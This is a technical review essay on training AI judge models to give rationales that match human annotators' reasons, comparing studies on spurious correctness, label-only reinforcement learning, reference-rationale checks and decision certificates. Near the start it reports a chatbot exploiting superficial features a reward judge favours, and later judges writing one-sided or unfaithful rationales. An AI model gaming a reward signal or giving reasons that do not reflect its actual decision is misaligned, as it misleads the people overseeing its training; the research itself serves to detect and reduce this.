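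Lai and colleagues suggest that the chatbot learned to exploit superficial features that RRM-32B rewards. Length alone is unlikely to explain this, because they penalised responses much longer than the reference. But the two judges also differ in size and training history, so we can't conclude from a single collapse that the rationales caused it.

On HelpSteer3, the correlation across several judges between the judge's label accuracy and the chatbots' benchmark scores was 0.37. The correlation was 0.95 for a stricter measure, the share of all cases in which the judge's verdict matches the label and its rationale passes the check.

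RRM-32B accounts for much of that difference. Lai and colleagues also report scores for six other judges, all Qwen models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, some with further training. For these six, the correlation is 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. Checking the rationale still seems to improve the prediction, but when no judge is as unusual as RRM-32B, label accuracy predicts much better than the 0.37 correlation suggests.

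### What training on labels does to the reasons

Both groups also trained judges with a reward that depended only on the verdict. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, rationale consistency fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.2385 to 0.1677 on the creative-writing cases. The HelpSteer3 drop is from about 1.1 recovered points per case to about 0.9.

The form of the rationales changed much more. DeepSeek-R1 checked every listed reason for seven flaws, including *one-sided praise*, praising one response without comparing it to the other. In the Mars example, "A names the discoverer" would count because it doesn't mention B. One-sided praise rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of reasons. Remarks about style alone and claims that nobody could check against the responses also became more common.

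Wang and colleagues attribute this to the effort that careful judging takes. Counting characters or tracing a bug raises the reward only a little, so a judge can skip these checks, rely on easier cues, and keep nearly the same reward. Their training curves fit this explanation. A second judge, which also had to match the human reasons to earn its reward, reached nearly the same label reward during training, but its rationales stayed much closer to the human ones. We would expect this from Sun and colleagues' proof.

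A more charitable reading is that annotators often chose the response that simply looked better, and wrote about errors because the form asked for reasons. A judge trained on their choices would then move towards favouring style, and this would appear as a decline on the benchmark because GPT-5 had removed the subjective comments. The second judge's better results on outside benchmarks count against this reading, but those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge can identify the better response, and the annotators may have chosen on other grounds.

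Lai and colleagues got mixed results. The table gives spurious correctness, in per cent, before and after label-only training on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 |
| RewardBench2 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 20.1 | 29.0 |
| PPE-Preference | 45.2 | 47.4 | 36.9 | 45.7 |

The 14-billion-parameter judge got clearly worse on all three. Additional lucky verdicts don't fully explain this. On HelpSteer3, the share of all cases with both a matching verdict and a passing rationale fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, so the judge also lost good rationales it used to write.

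The 8-billion-parameter judge hardly changed. It even improved in absolute terms on RewardBench2, where its label accuracy rose from 82.7% to 89.2% and the share of cases with both parts right rose from 62.4% to 66.1%. Label-only training can therefore damage the reasons, but it doesn't always, and two model sizes aren't enough to tell when it will.

The damage to the 14B judge did not show up in the chatbot trained with it either. That chatbot averaged 59.4, against 59.1 for the one trained with the original 14B judge. With the 8B judges, the chatbot trained with the label-trained judge scored lower, at 57.6 against 58.1. These differences are small enough to be noise. Still, if spurious rationales directly made chatbots worse, as Lai and colleagues claim, a rise of seven to nine points in such rationales should have lowered the scores noticeably.

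### Who wrote the reference rationales?

Spurious correctness depends on the reference rationale, but two of the three benchmarks, RewardBench2 and PPE-Preference, contain only labels and no rationales from annotators. For these, Lai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro each pair of responses with its label and asked it to explain why the preferred response was better. These references are draws from a hinted proposal, like the rationales in prompt posterior sampling, and have the same bias. They told Gemini to justify the label by minor factors such as tone or formatting if the responses didn't differ in substance, so it would justify even a mistaken label.

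That must have happened fairly often. When Gemini 3 Pro judged PPE-Preference pairs without seeing the label, it agreed with the label 62.7% of the time. So for more than a third of the pairs, it wrote a reference in favour of a response it would not have picked itself.

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest spurious correctness of any judge, at 1.6% on PPE-Preference and 1.7% on RewardBench2, but it also decides whether each rationale matches the reference. Its low rates mostly reflect its agreement with itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 with thinking also has low rates (6.9% and 3.4%). But two strong models may both explain their judgments in ways that the annotators don't.

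The HelpSteer3 references have a better claim to represent people, because Gemini wrote them from three annotators' comments. Its instructions were to follow the majority, treat the annotators' findings as true, and favour objective errors over preferences about tone or style where the annotators disagreed. Those instructions are sensible for producing a good rationale, but they make the references lean towards respectable reasons as a record of why the three people chose. GPT-5's list in the other study leans the same way.

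Lai and colleagues tested the check against human judgement on 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which Qwen3-14B had matched the label. People decided whether each rationale agreed with the reference, and Gemini's decisions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.90 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected). A checker that approved every rationale would score 0.75 if F1 treats agreement as the thing to detect and about 60% of the rationales agree, so 0.90 is less impressive than it looks. The test also covers only whether rationales agree with the reference, so it doesn't show whether the reference gives the annotators' reasons.

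The two studies use the same dataset, but their results for the best models differ widely. Gemini 3 Pro fails Lai and colleagues' check on only 5.6% of its label-matching HelpSteer3 cases, yet no model in Wang and colleagues' study recovered much more than 0.4 of the human points. Much of the gap must come from the different standards. A rationale passes Lai and colleagues' check if it names the decisive factor, but it gets full marks from Wang and colleagues only if it includes every point the annotators made. The first standard is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether the judge identified the main issue.

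Lai and colleagues concede that a pair can have several valid reasons and that a strict check may reject some of them, but they think this matters little because strong models rarely fail the check. This is a fair argument that the references are good reasons, but it doesn't show that they are the annotator's reasons. If the Mars annotator chose A for its length and the reference cites accuracy, the check will reject the one rationale that states her criterion.

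### When people explain choices they did not make

Even a perfect record of what annotators wrote might not show why they chose their labels. Psychologists have doubted people's explanations of their own choices at least since Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article "Telling more than we can know", which *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* takes as its starting point.

*Choice blindness* experiments test the doubt directly. In the original experiment, by Johansson and colleagues, people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the photographs and hand them the face they had rejected. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that people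 noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70% were still undetected after the experiment ended. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, so those reasons can't have been why they chose the other one.

Such invented reasons may be hard to spot by their wording. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers have compared the reasons for swapped and unswapped choices on markers such as certainty, specificity and emotionality, and found no significant difference.

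The same effect can occur in preference annotation. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people recruited online compared AI-written texts, and each person's choice was swapped four times. Of the 50, 39 noticed none of the swaps and the other 11 each noticed at least one, so between 78% and 94.5% of the 200 swaps went undetected. Some explanations referred to features of the swapped-in text, some contained only vague praise, and others fitted the original choice even though the person had not objected to the swap.

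That third kind suggests that some people retain a trace of their real preference. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* goes further, using measurements of pupil size to argue that people sometimes detect a swap without reporting it. *Aligning to Illusions* points out that this makes little difference to a developer who collects only labels, because an annotator who stays silent leaves the wrong label in place. Unreported detection matters more for how we interpret annotators' reasons, because someone who notices the swap and politely plays along may still know why she made her original choice.

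These experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made, but not that the reasons people give for their actual choices are usually false. The risk of a false reason probably also depends on the kind of reason. An expert who writes that a slogan exceeds 100 characters has presumably counted, and may have chosen on that basis. An annotator who calls one condolence message "warmer" than another is more like the participants in the photograph experiment. By discarding subjective comments, GPT-5 may have kept the more trustworthy reasons but left out criteria that people use.

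Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. Wang and colleagues recommend it partly because annotators who must explain themselves evaluate more carefully. If so, the comments in HelpSteer3 describe the judgements of people who knew they would have to justify their choice. The Mars annotator chose A without giving a reason, and she may have used a quicker criterion than any of them. Her choices on pairs where accuracy and length conflict would be better evidence of that criterion than an explanation she gave afterwards.

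### Do these results apply to filtered fine-tuning?

Both groups trained their judges by reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues with GRPO and Lai and colleagues with PPO. Neither group fine-tuned a judge on label-matching rationales, so the effect of label-only training on reasons remains untested for the methods in the earlier sections.

The figures for *untrained* judges apply directly to filtering, because spurious correctness counts only verdicts that match the label, which are the ones a filter keeps. If a developer ran Qwen3-14B once on each HelpSteer3 case and kept the rationales that matched the label, about 40% of the kept rationales would fail Lai and colleagues' check. With RRM-32B, 59% would fail.

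The filter also uses only the verdict, so it doesn't push rationales towards the annotators' reasons either. It can favour careful comparisons over one-sided praise only if the comparisons reach the labelled verdict more often.

The decline may be slower with STaR than with reinforcement learning. One-sided praise went from 17.8% to 62.0% of reasons, so its odds grew by a factor of about 7.5. If one-sided rationales matched the label 80% of the time and comparative ones 70%, one round of rejection sampling, fitted completely, would multiply those odds by 0.80/0.70, or 1.14. The same change would then take about 15 rounds, and Lee and colleagues ran five. Reinforcement learning draws new rationales throughout training, so small advantages can compound over many updates. STaR trains on a fixed set in each round, so a developer who stops after a round or two should end up with reasons much like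 those the judge started with, including, for Qwen3-14B, mostly the same 40% of failures.

Methods that give the model the label as a hint could lead to one-sided rationales faster, because asking a model to justify a given answer is close to asking for one-sided praise. Gemini 3 Pro was similarly instructed to highlight traits that supported the verdict when it wrote the reference rationales. A judge trained on such texts could start writing one-sided rationales in the first round, and checking label agreement would not reveal this.

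## What checks can be added to label agreement?

Developers can require a rationale to pass other checks besides leading to the label. The checks in recent work improve rationales by their designers' own measures, and some also make judges more accurate. But they select reasons that are specific, true or close to a reference, and the annotator's reason may have been none of these.

Each check makes the likelihood in Bayes' rule more demanding. If *d*(*z*) is the probability that rationale *z* passes the extra check, the kept rationales follow

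$$P(z\mid\text{kept})=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,c(z,y)\,d(z)}{\sum_{z'}p(z'\mid x)\,c(z',y)\,d(z')}$$

In the Mars example, rejecting texts that give no reason leaves "A is accurate" at 60% and "A is longer" at 40%. Checking that the stated reason is true leaves the same split, because A is both accurate and longer. A check can change the ratio only if it treats the two reasons differently, and the label provides no basis for that.

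### Does the rationale predict the label without the hint?

A model that sees the label while writing a rationale will almost certainly give a matching verdict. In *RationalRewards*, which trains a judge to compare AI-generated images, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for the verdict again with the label hidden. A 32-billion-parameter teacher model first sees which image people preferred and, for each aspect, such as faithfulness to the prompt, writes a justification, two scores and a winner. It then predicts the preference from the images and the rationale alone. About 72% of the rationales lead it to predict the label, and an 8-billion-parameter student learns to write these without seeing the label.

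This second prediction tests *p*(*y*|*z*,*x*), the likelihood that Bayes' rule calls for. The rationales still come from the hinted proposal, though, and the method has no importance weights. For the Mars pair, suppose the second prediction is a sampled verdict, so that the empty rationale passes half the time:

| Rationale | Hinted proposal | After re-prediction | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
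| "A is accurate" | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.545 |
| "A is longer" | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.364 |
| (empty) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.091 |

The check removes half of the empty texts but leaves accuracy six times as common as length.

Predicting the preference a second time, from the rationale, does not filter out bad rationales if the text states the verdict. Wang and colleagues count a rationale as valid if it contains enough information to predict the preference, but their template includes a line such as "Winner: A" for every aspect, which makes the preference easy to predict. A developer could delete the winners, scores and summary before the second prediction, but a paragraph that only praises A would still reveal the answer.

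The 72% pass rate suggests that the teacher didn't simply copy the winner lines, since copying would have made nearly everything pass. Without a hint, the same teacher agreed with human preferences 64 to 76% of the time on five benchmarks. The images differ, so the comparison is rough, but the teacher may often judge the images without relying on the hint. If so, the check would mostly drop the cases where the teacher disagrees with people, which are the ones the hint was meant to correct.

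One check is to repeat the procedure with the labels flipped and measure how often rationales for wrong labels pass. If 60% of them passed, compared with 72% of rationales for right labels, passing would raise the odds that a label was right by a factor of only 0.72/0.60, or 1.2.

The trained student agreed with people on 80.1% of image-editing pairs in GenAI-Bench, compared with 62.8% for a student that learned from the teacher's ordinary, unhinted judgements. Wang and colleagues credit their whole procedure for the gap. But the weaker student seems to have had no human labels to learn from, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the check and how much to the labels.

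### Scoring rationales by their probability

Another approach is to write several rationales per case and keep the one with the best score. The *GRAM-R²* team (Wang and colleagues, a different group) use their label-justifying model to write several "proofs" for each label, and score each one by

$$-\,\frac{\log\pi(z\mid x,y)}{\log\pi(z)}$$

Here π is the proof-writing model's probability for the text, first with the case and label in the prompt and then with neither. Scores are at most 0, and higher is better. A proof scores well if it is likely given the case and label but unlikely without them, so stock phrases that would suit any case score badly.

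Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, start with rationales whose verdict matches the label and score each by *R*\*, the average probability of the rationale's tokens multiplied by the average probability of the answer's tokens. This resembles the numerator of Bayes' rule, *p*(*z*|*x*) *p*(*y*|*z*,*x*), but they keep only the top-scoring text, whereas a sampler would draw texts in proportion to that numerator.

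The two scores can disagree about the same pair of rationales. Suppose that each has 20 equally likely tokens, that the answer is equally likely after both, and that the label in the prompt makes no difference to their probabilities:

| Rationale | Log-probability in context | Log-probability alone | *GRAM-R²* score | First factor of *R*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic praise of A's accuracy | −4 | −10 | −0.40 | 0.82 |
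| Points out that B misses a moon | −8 | −60 | −0.13 | 0.67 |

The *GRAM-R²* score selects the specific rationale, while *R*\* selects the generic one, so *GRAM-R²* is the better choice for developers who want a judge to cite evidence. However, it compares the rationale's log-probability given the full context with its log-probability given no context, so a text that quotes both responses at length can score well without justifying the label. Replacing log π(*z*) with log π(*z*|*x*), and the ratio with a difference, would isolate the label's contribution. In a consistent model, that difference equals log *p*(*y*|*z*,*x*) − log *p*(*y*|*x*), the amount by which the rationale raises the label's log-probability. A rationale that only states the label, such as "Winner: A", would still score well on this measure.

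Another problem with *R*\* is that it averages token probabilities, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies them. If a 120-token rationale supports B and then switches to A at one token with probability 0.001, the switch lowers an average of 0.9 by less than 1%, but it would make the product about 900 times smaller. The score therefore barely penalises the abrupt reversals that let a rationale reach a label it doesn't support.

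The main results don't show a large effect from either score alone. Chen and colleagues report that their base model scored 90.4% on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, and 92.0% after reinforcement learning on labels. Fine-tuning the base model on the trained model's rationales, selected by *R*\*, gave 92.1%. The *GRAM-R²* judge beat an ordinary generative judge by 6.9 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style. That gain came from the whole procedure, which included 1.5 million examples where the judge predicted the label itself and the proof justified that prediction.

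### Requiring the same verdict in both orders

Language models often favour a response because of its position. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) therefore show a teacher model each pair of stories twice, reversing the order the second time. The model writes a rationale and verdict each time without seeing the label, which is a professional screenwriter's choice. The researchers keep the case only if both verdicts match the label.

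Two independent guesses both match a two-way label a quarter of the time, so this check halves the number of lucky guesses kept. In the earlier example with 60 sound drafts and 40 guesses, the share of guesses among kept rationales falls from 27% to 16%, if sound drafts disagree with the label only when it is wrong. A model that always picks the first response never passes, but the check doesn't separate length from accuracy, because a model that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict in both orders.

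Li and colleagues kept about 1,400 of more than 4,000 pairs, roughly a third, which is uncomfortably close to the 25% that random guessing would give. Position bias could explain the low yield, in which case the pairs they kept may be sound, but the teacher may also have disagreed with the screenwriters about what makes a good story. Li and colleagues used only the labels of the rejected pairs in a later round of reinforcement learning.

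### Rewarding the annotators' own points

When annotators have written comments, a developer can reward a judge for making the same points. Wang and colleagues at Qwen did this with the HelpSteer3 comments. Their reward for the reasons is *average precision*, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list:

$$R_{\text{rationale}}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_k P_k\,m_k$$

*H* is the number of points the human annotators made, *m*ₖ is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and *P*ₖ is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. If the annotators made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, it is 0.16. The reward stays the same if the verdict equals the label and becomes 0 if it doesn't.

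Both factors are necessary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, because the reward did not depend on the verdict. When they rewarded the product of the two factors, rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 0.2505 to 0.3718, whereas label-only training had lowered it. The higher figure corresponds to about 1.6 recovered points per case. One-sided praise, which label-only training had made much more common, almost disappeared.

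The judges also became more accurate on outside tests. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding comparisons, the 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0%, up from 75.7% with label-only training. Coding improved most, from 76.2% to 95.2%, while mathematics stayed at 82.1%. A chatbot trained with the new judge scored 69.1% on creative-writing prompts, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the label-only judge. These results are stronger evidence than the rise in rationale consistency, because the training rewarded something close to that consistency.

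The gains transferred only weakly to other annotators. On creative-writing cases annotated by a separate group, rationale consistency rose from 0.2385 to 0.2526. The new reward did prevent the decline caused by label-only training, but the judge may have learned mainly what HelpSteer3 annotators tend to write about, excluding the subjective comments that GPT-5 had removed.

A judge can also inflate its average precision by writing a long list. An extra reason at the end never lowers the score, and raises it if the reason happens to match. In the example with a score of 0.42, a third match in 20th place would add about 0.04. Wang and colleagues limit the list to five reasons when they test a judge but not when they train it.

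### Rewarding agreement with a reference rationale

*R-Align*, the training method of Lai and colleagues, gives a reward of 1 if both the verdict matches the label and the rationale identifies the decisive factors given in a reference, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references in the same way as for the benchmarks. Using Gemini to check every rationale during training was too expensive, so GPT-OSS-120B checked them instead. On HelpSteer3, GPT-OSS-120B's decisions agreed with Gemini's with an F1 score of 0.84.

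The same check could filter rationales for fine-tuning. If the developer pools all the draws, the untrained Qwen3-14B judge on HelpSteer3 would take an average of 2.25 draws per kept rationale instead of 1.35. That is little extra sampling for removing the two fifths of label-matching rationales that fail the check.

Lai and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. The table gives spurious correctness for the 14-billion-parameter judge, in per cent.

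| Benchmark | Before training | Label-only training | *R-Align* |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| RewardBench2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

Label accuracy didn't suffer. On HelpSteer3 it was 76.3%, slightly above the 75.5% of the label-only judge.

Because Gemini wrote the references for training and testing and also graded the tests, the drops in the table show that the judge's explanations became more like Gemini's. The chatbots trained with these judges provide a more independent test. With the 14B judges, their average over eight benchmarks was 61.7 for *R-Align* and 59.4 for label-only training. With the 8B judges, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6. Most of the gain came from open-ended conversation. On IFBench, which tests exact instruction-following, the chatbot trained with the 8B *R-Align* judge scored 26.9, below both the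 label-only version (30.3) and the original chatbot (32.0).

A rationale can pass by listing every difference the reference might mention, because the check looks for the decisive factors and doesn't obviously penalise extra ones. The larger risk is that the reference's reason differs from the annotator's, because *R-Align* then trains the judge to stop giving the annotator's reason.

### Decision certificates

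Sun and colleagues don't use reference rationales. They treat a rationale as a *decision certificate*, an argument that should establish the verdict from facts about the two responses. The judge fills in a template where, for each relevant criterion, it records an observation about each response and picks a winner, and then it gives a verdict. Language-model checks give the certificate three scores between 0 and 1.

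*Soundness* measures whether the claims are true and the inferences follow. A conclusion scores only as high as the weakest claim behind it, and a criterion only as high as its weakest conclusion. Soundness is the weighted geometric mean of the criterion scores. For general questions, correctness has a weight of 0.30, so a false claim with a validity of 0.1 under that criterion multiplies soundness by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5.

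*Coverage* measures whether the certificate deals with the issues that matter. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six such issues from the question and the responses, without access to the rationale or its verdict. Each claim can match at most one issue, and an unsupported claim earns less credit.

*Decision support* measures whether the verdict would survive the worst case on everything the certificate leaves out. Let ω*ₖ* be the weight of criterion *k*, and let *d*ₖ be 1 if a verified comparison favours the chosen response, 0 for a tie and −1 if it favours the other. Then

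$$B=\sum_{k\text{ verified}}\omega_k d_k-\sum_{k\text{ not verified}}\omega_k,\qquad S_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1+B}{2}$$

The weights for general questions are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for instruction-following, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. In the Mars example, a certificate containing only the claim that A is correct has *B* = 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so its decision support is 0.30. Adding that A is more complete and that the responses tie on the other two criteria raises its decision support to 0.775. A certificate containing only the claim that A is longer has a decision support of 0, because length is not among the criteria.

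The final quality score is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them gives the whole certificate a zero. If the annotator chose by length, an honest account of her choice gets the lowest possible score. The designers intend this because they want a well-justified verdict. But the criteria and weights come from a language model and the developer, not from the annotator.

The scores can separate rationales that label agreement treats alike. In one example, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gave 6.62 hours, and response B made a conversion error and gave about five minutes. Two rationales chose A. The first identified the error and scored 0.981. The second, which called B's five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A largely for its presentation, scored 0.488.

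Sun and colleagues turn these differences into training data. They sample eight judgements per case and rank those with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. When all eight verdicts match the label, they pair the best certificate with the worst if their scores differ by more than 0.25. They then train the judge by direct preference optimisation, which makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. About 3,000 of their 8,000 pairs come from cases where every verdict was right, so the label alone could not have shown which rationale to prefer.

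Adding those pairs raised the share of RM-Bench comparisons that a Llama judge got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. It also brought the judge's reasons closer to people's, though the match is still poor. Average precision against the HelpSteer3 annotators' points was 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the all-correct pairs and 0.262 with them. Because the judge was not trained on human reasons, this is some of the better evidence that a check without reference rationales can improve a model's rationales.

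The other benchmark scores for *GRAM-R²* are safer to compare within one paper than across papers. It scores 81.0% on JudgeBench in the Qwen team's table and 43.7% in Sun and colleagues' table. The second figure counts only pairs judged correctly in both orders, which explains at least part of the difference. But the two papers also differ on RM-Bench, where they report 85.7% and 69.8%, respectively.

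To see what the scores miss, Sun and colleagues edited 2,000 judgements and counted an edit as detected if the combined score fell by more than 0.05.

| Edit to the judgement | Share where the score fell (%) |
|---|---|
| Replace the evidence with invented details | 89.5 |
| Reverse the verdict | 92.0 |
| Remove important supporting points | 67.4 |
| Add a true advantage of the rejected response | 16.5 |
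| Add true but irrelevant details | 20.5 |

The last two edits are harmless, but the check wrongly flags them roughly one time in five or six. It also misses about a third of the rationales that leave out important points. One likely cause is that the list of issues used for the coverage score is incomplete. On 500 cases with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues on the reference list, and the larger GPT-4o found 30%. A rationale that names the issue a person cared about will often get no coverage credit for it.

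### Editing the response

A more direct test of a stated reason is to remove the feature it cites and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the judge's stated reason for preferring A is that A gets the number of moons right. The developer changes A to "Mars has one moon, Phobos, which Asaph Hall discovered in 1877", which is wrong but still longer than B. If the judge still chooses A, accuracy wasn't necessary for that verdict. To use this test as a filter, the developer would keep the rationale only if the judge gave the recorded label on the original pair but not on the edited one.

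Sun and colleagues ran a related test on 1,000 edited pairs. They edited one response slightly to change an important issue, then measured whether the new rationale included an updated assessment of that issue and whether it repeated a claim that the edit had made false.

| Judge | Updated the assessment (%) | Repeated the outdated claim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 64.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 8B, certificate training | 88.9 | 11.1 |
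| Qwen 8B, untrained | 87.2 | 30.5 |
| Qwen 8B, certificate training | 93.4 | 7.3 |

The untrained Qwen judge's two rates add up to more than 100%, so some of its rationales both gave the new assessment and repeated the old claim.

These figures show that trained judges describe the responses more faithfully, but not that the described feature determined the verdict, because the test tracks changes in the rationale. A judge that picked the longer response every time could still report every edit accurately. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish whether the rationales reflect how the model decides.

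Testing whether an edit changes the verdict can also miss true reasons. Suppose a judge chooses response A if it is more accurate or longer, and it is both. Removing either advantage leaves the other, so neither edit changes the verdict and the filter would discard two true reasons. The developer would have to remove both together to see that they matter. Edits can also have side effects. Shortening a response usually removes information, so a changed verdict may be due to the shorter length or the missing information.

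Even a perfect editing test on the judge shows only what influences the judge's choices. To learn what influences the annotator, the developer has to show her the edited pair, which then serves as another pair with conflicting criteria. She has to click once more but doesn't have to write an explanation.

### What the checks cost

The table shows the human reasons and model calls that each check needs in addition to those for label agreement. It doesn't count the model calls used to generate the candidate rationales.

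| Check | Human reasons needed | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Re-prediction without the hint | None | 1 per rationale |
| Both orders | None | 1 per rationale |
| *GRAM-R²* proof score | About 40,500 examples with rationales, once | 2 scoring passes per rationale |
| *R*\* | None | None if token probabilities are stored |
| Combined reward | Comments on every case | 1 per case and 1 per rationale |
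| *R-Align* | Optional | 1 per case and 1 per rationale |
| Decision certificates | None | 1 per case and at least 2 per rationale |
| Editing test | None | At least 2 per rationale |

With eight rationales per case, re-prediction adds 8 calls and decision certificates add at least 17. The price per call matters as much as the number of calls. Sun and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini to list the issues because it costs about a seventeenth as much per token as GPT-4o.

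Human comments are harder to obtain. Wang and colleagues at Qwen argue that asking for reasons adds little work if annotators already have to justify their choices, since they only need to write their reasons as separate, concrete points. That helps when collecting new data, but many existing datasets contain only labels. Most of the training data used by Lai and colleagues lacked human comments, so they had Gemini write the references.

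A developer with a small annotation budget could use human reasons to test a check before relying on it. Testing takes far fewer comments than training. For example, 500 annotated cases were enough to show that the issue lists the coverage score is based on omit about 70% of what people noted.
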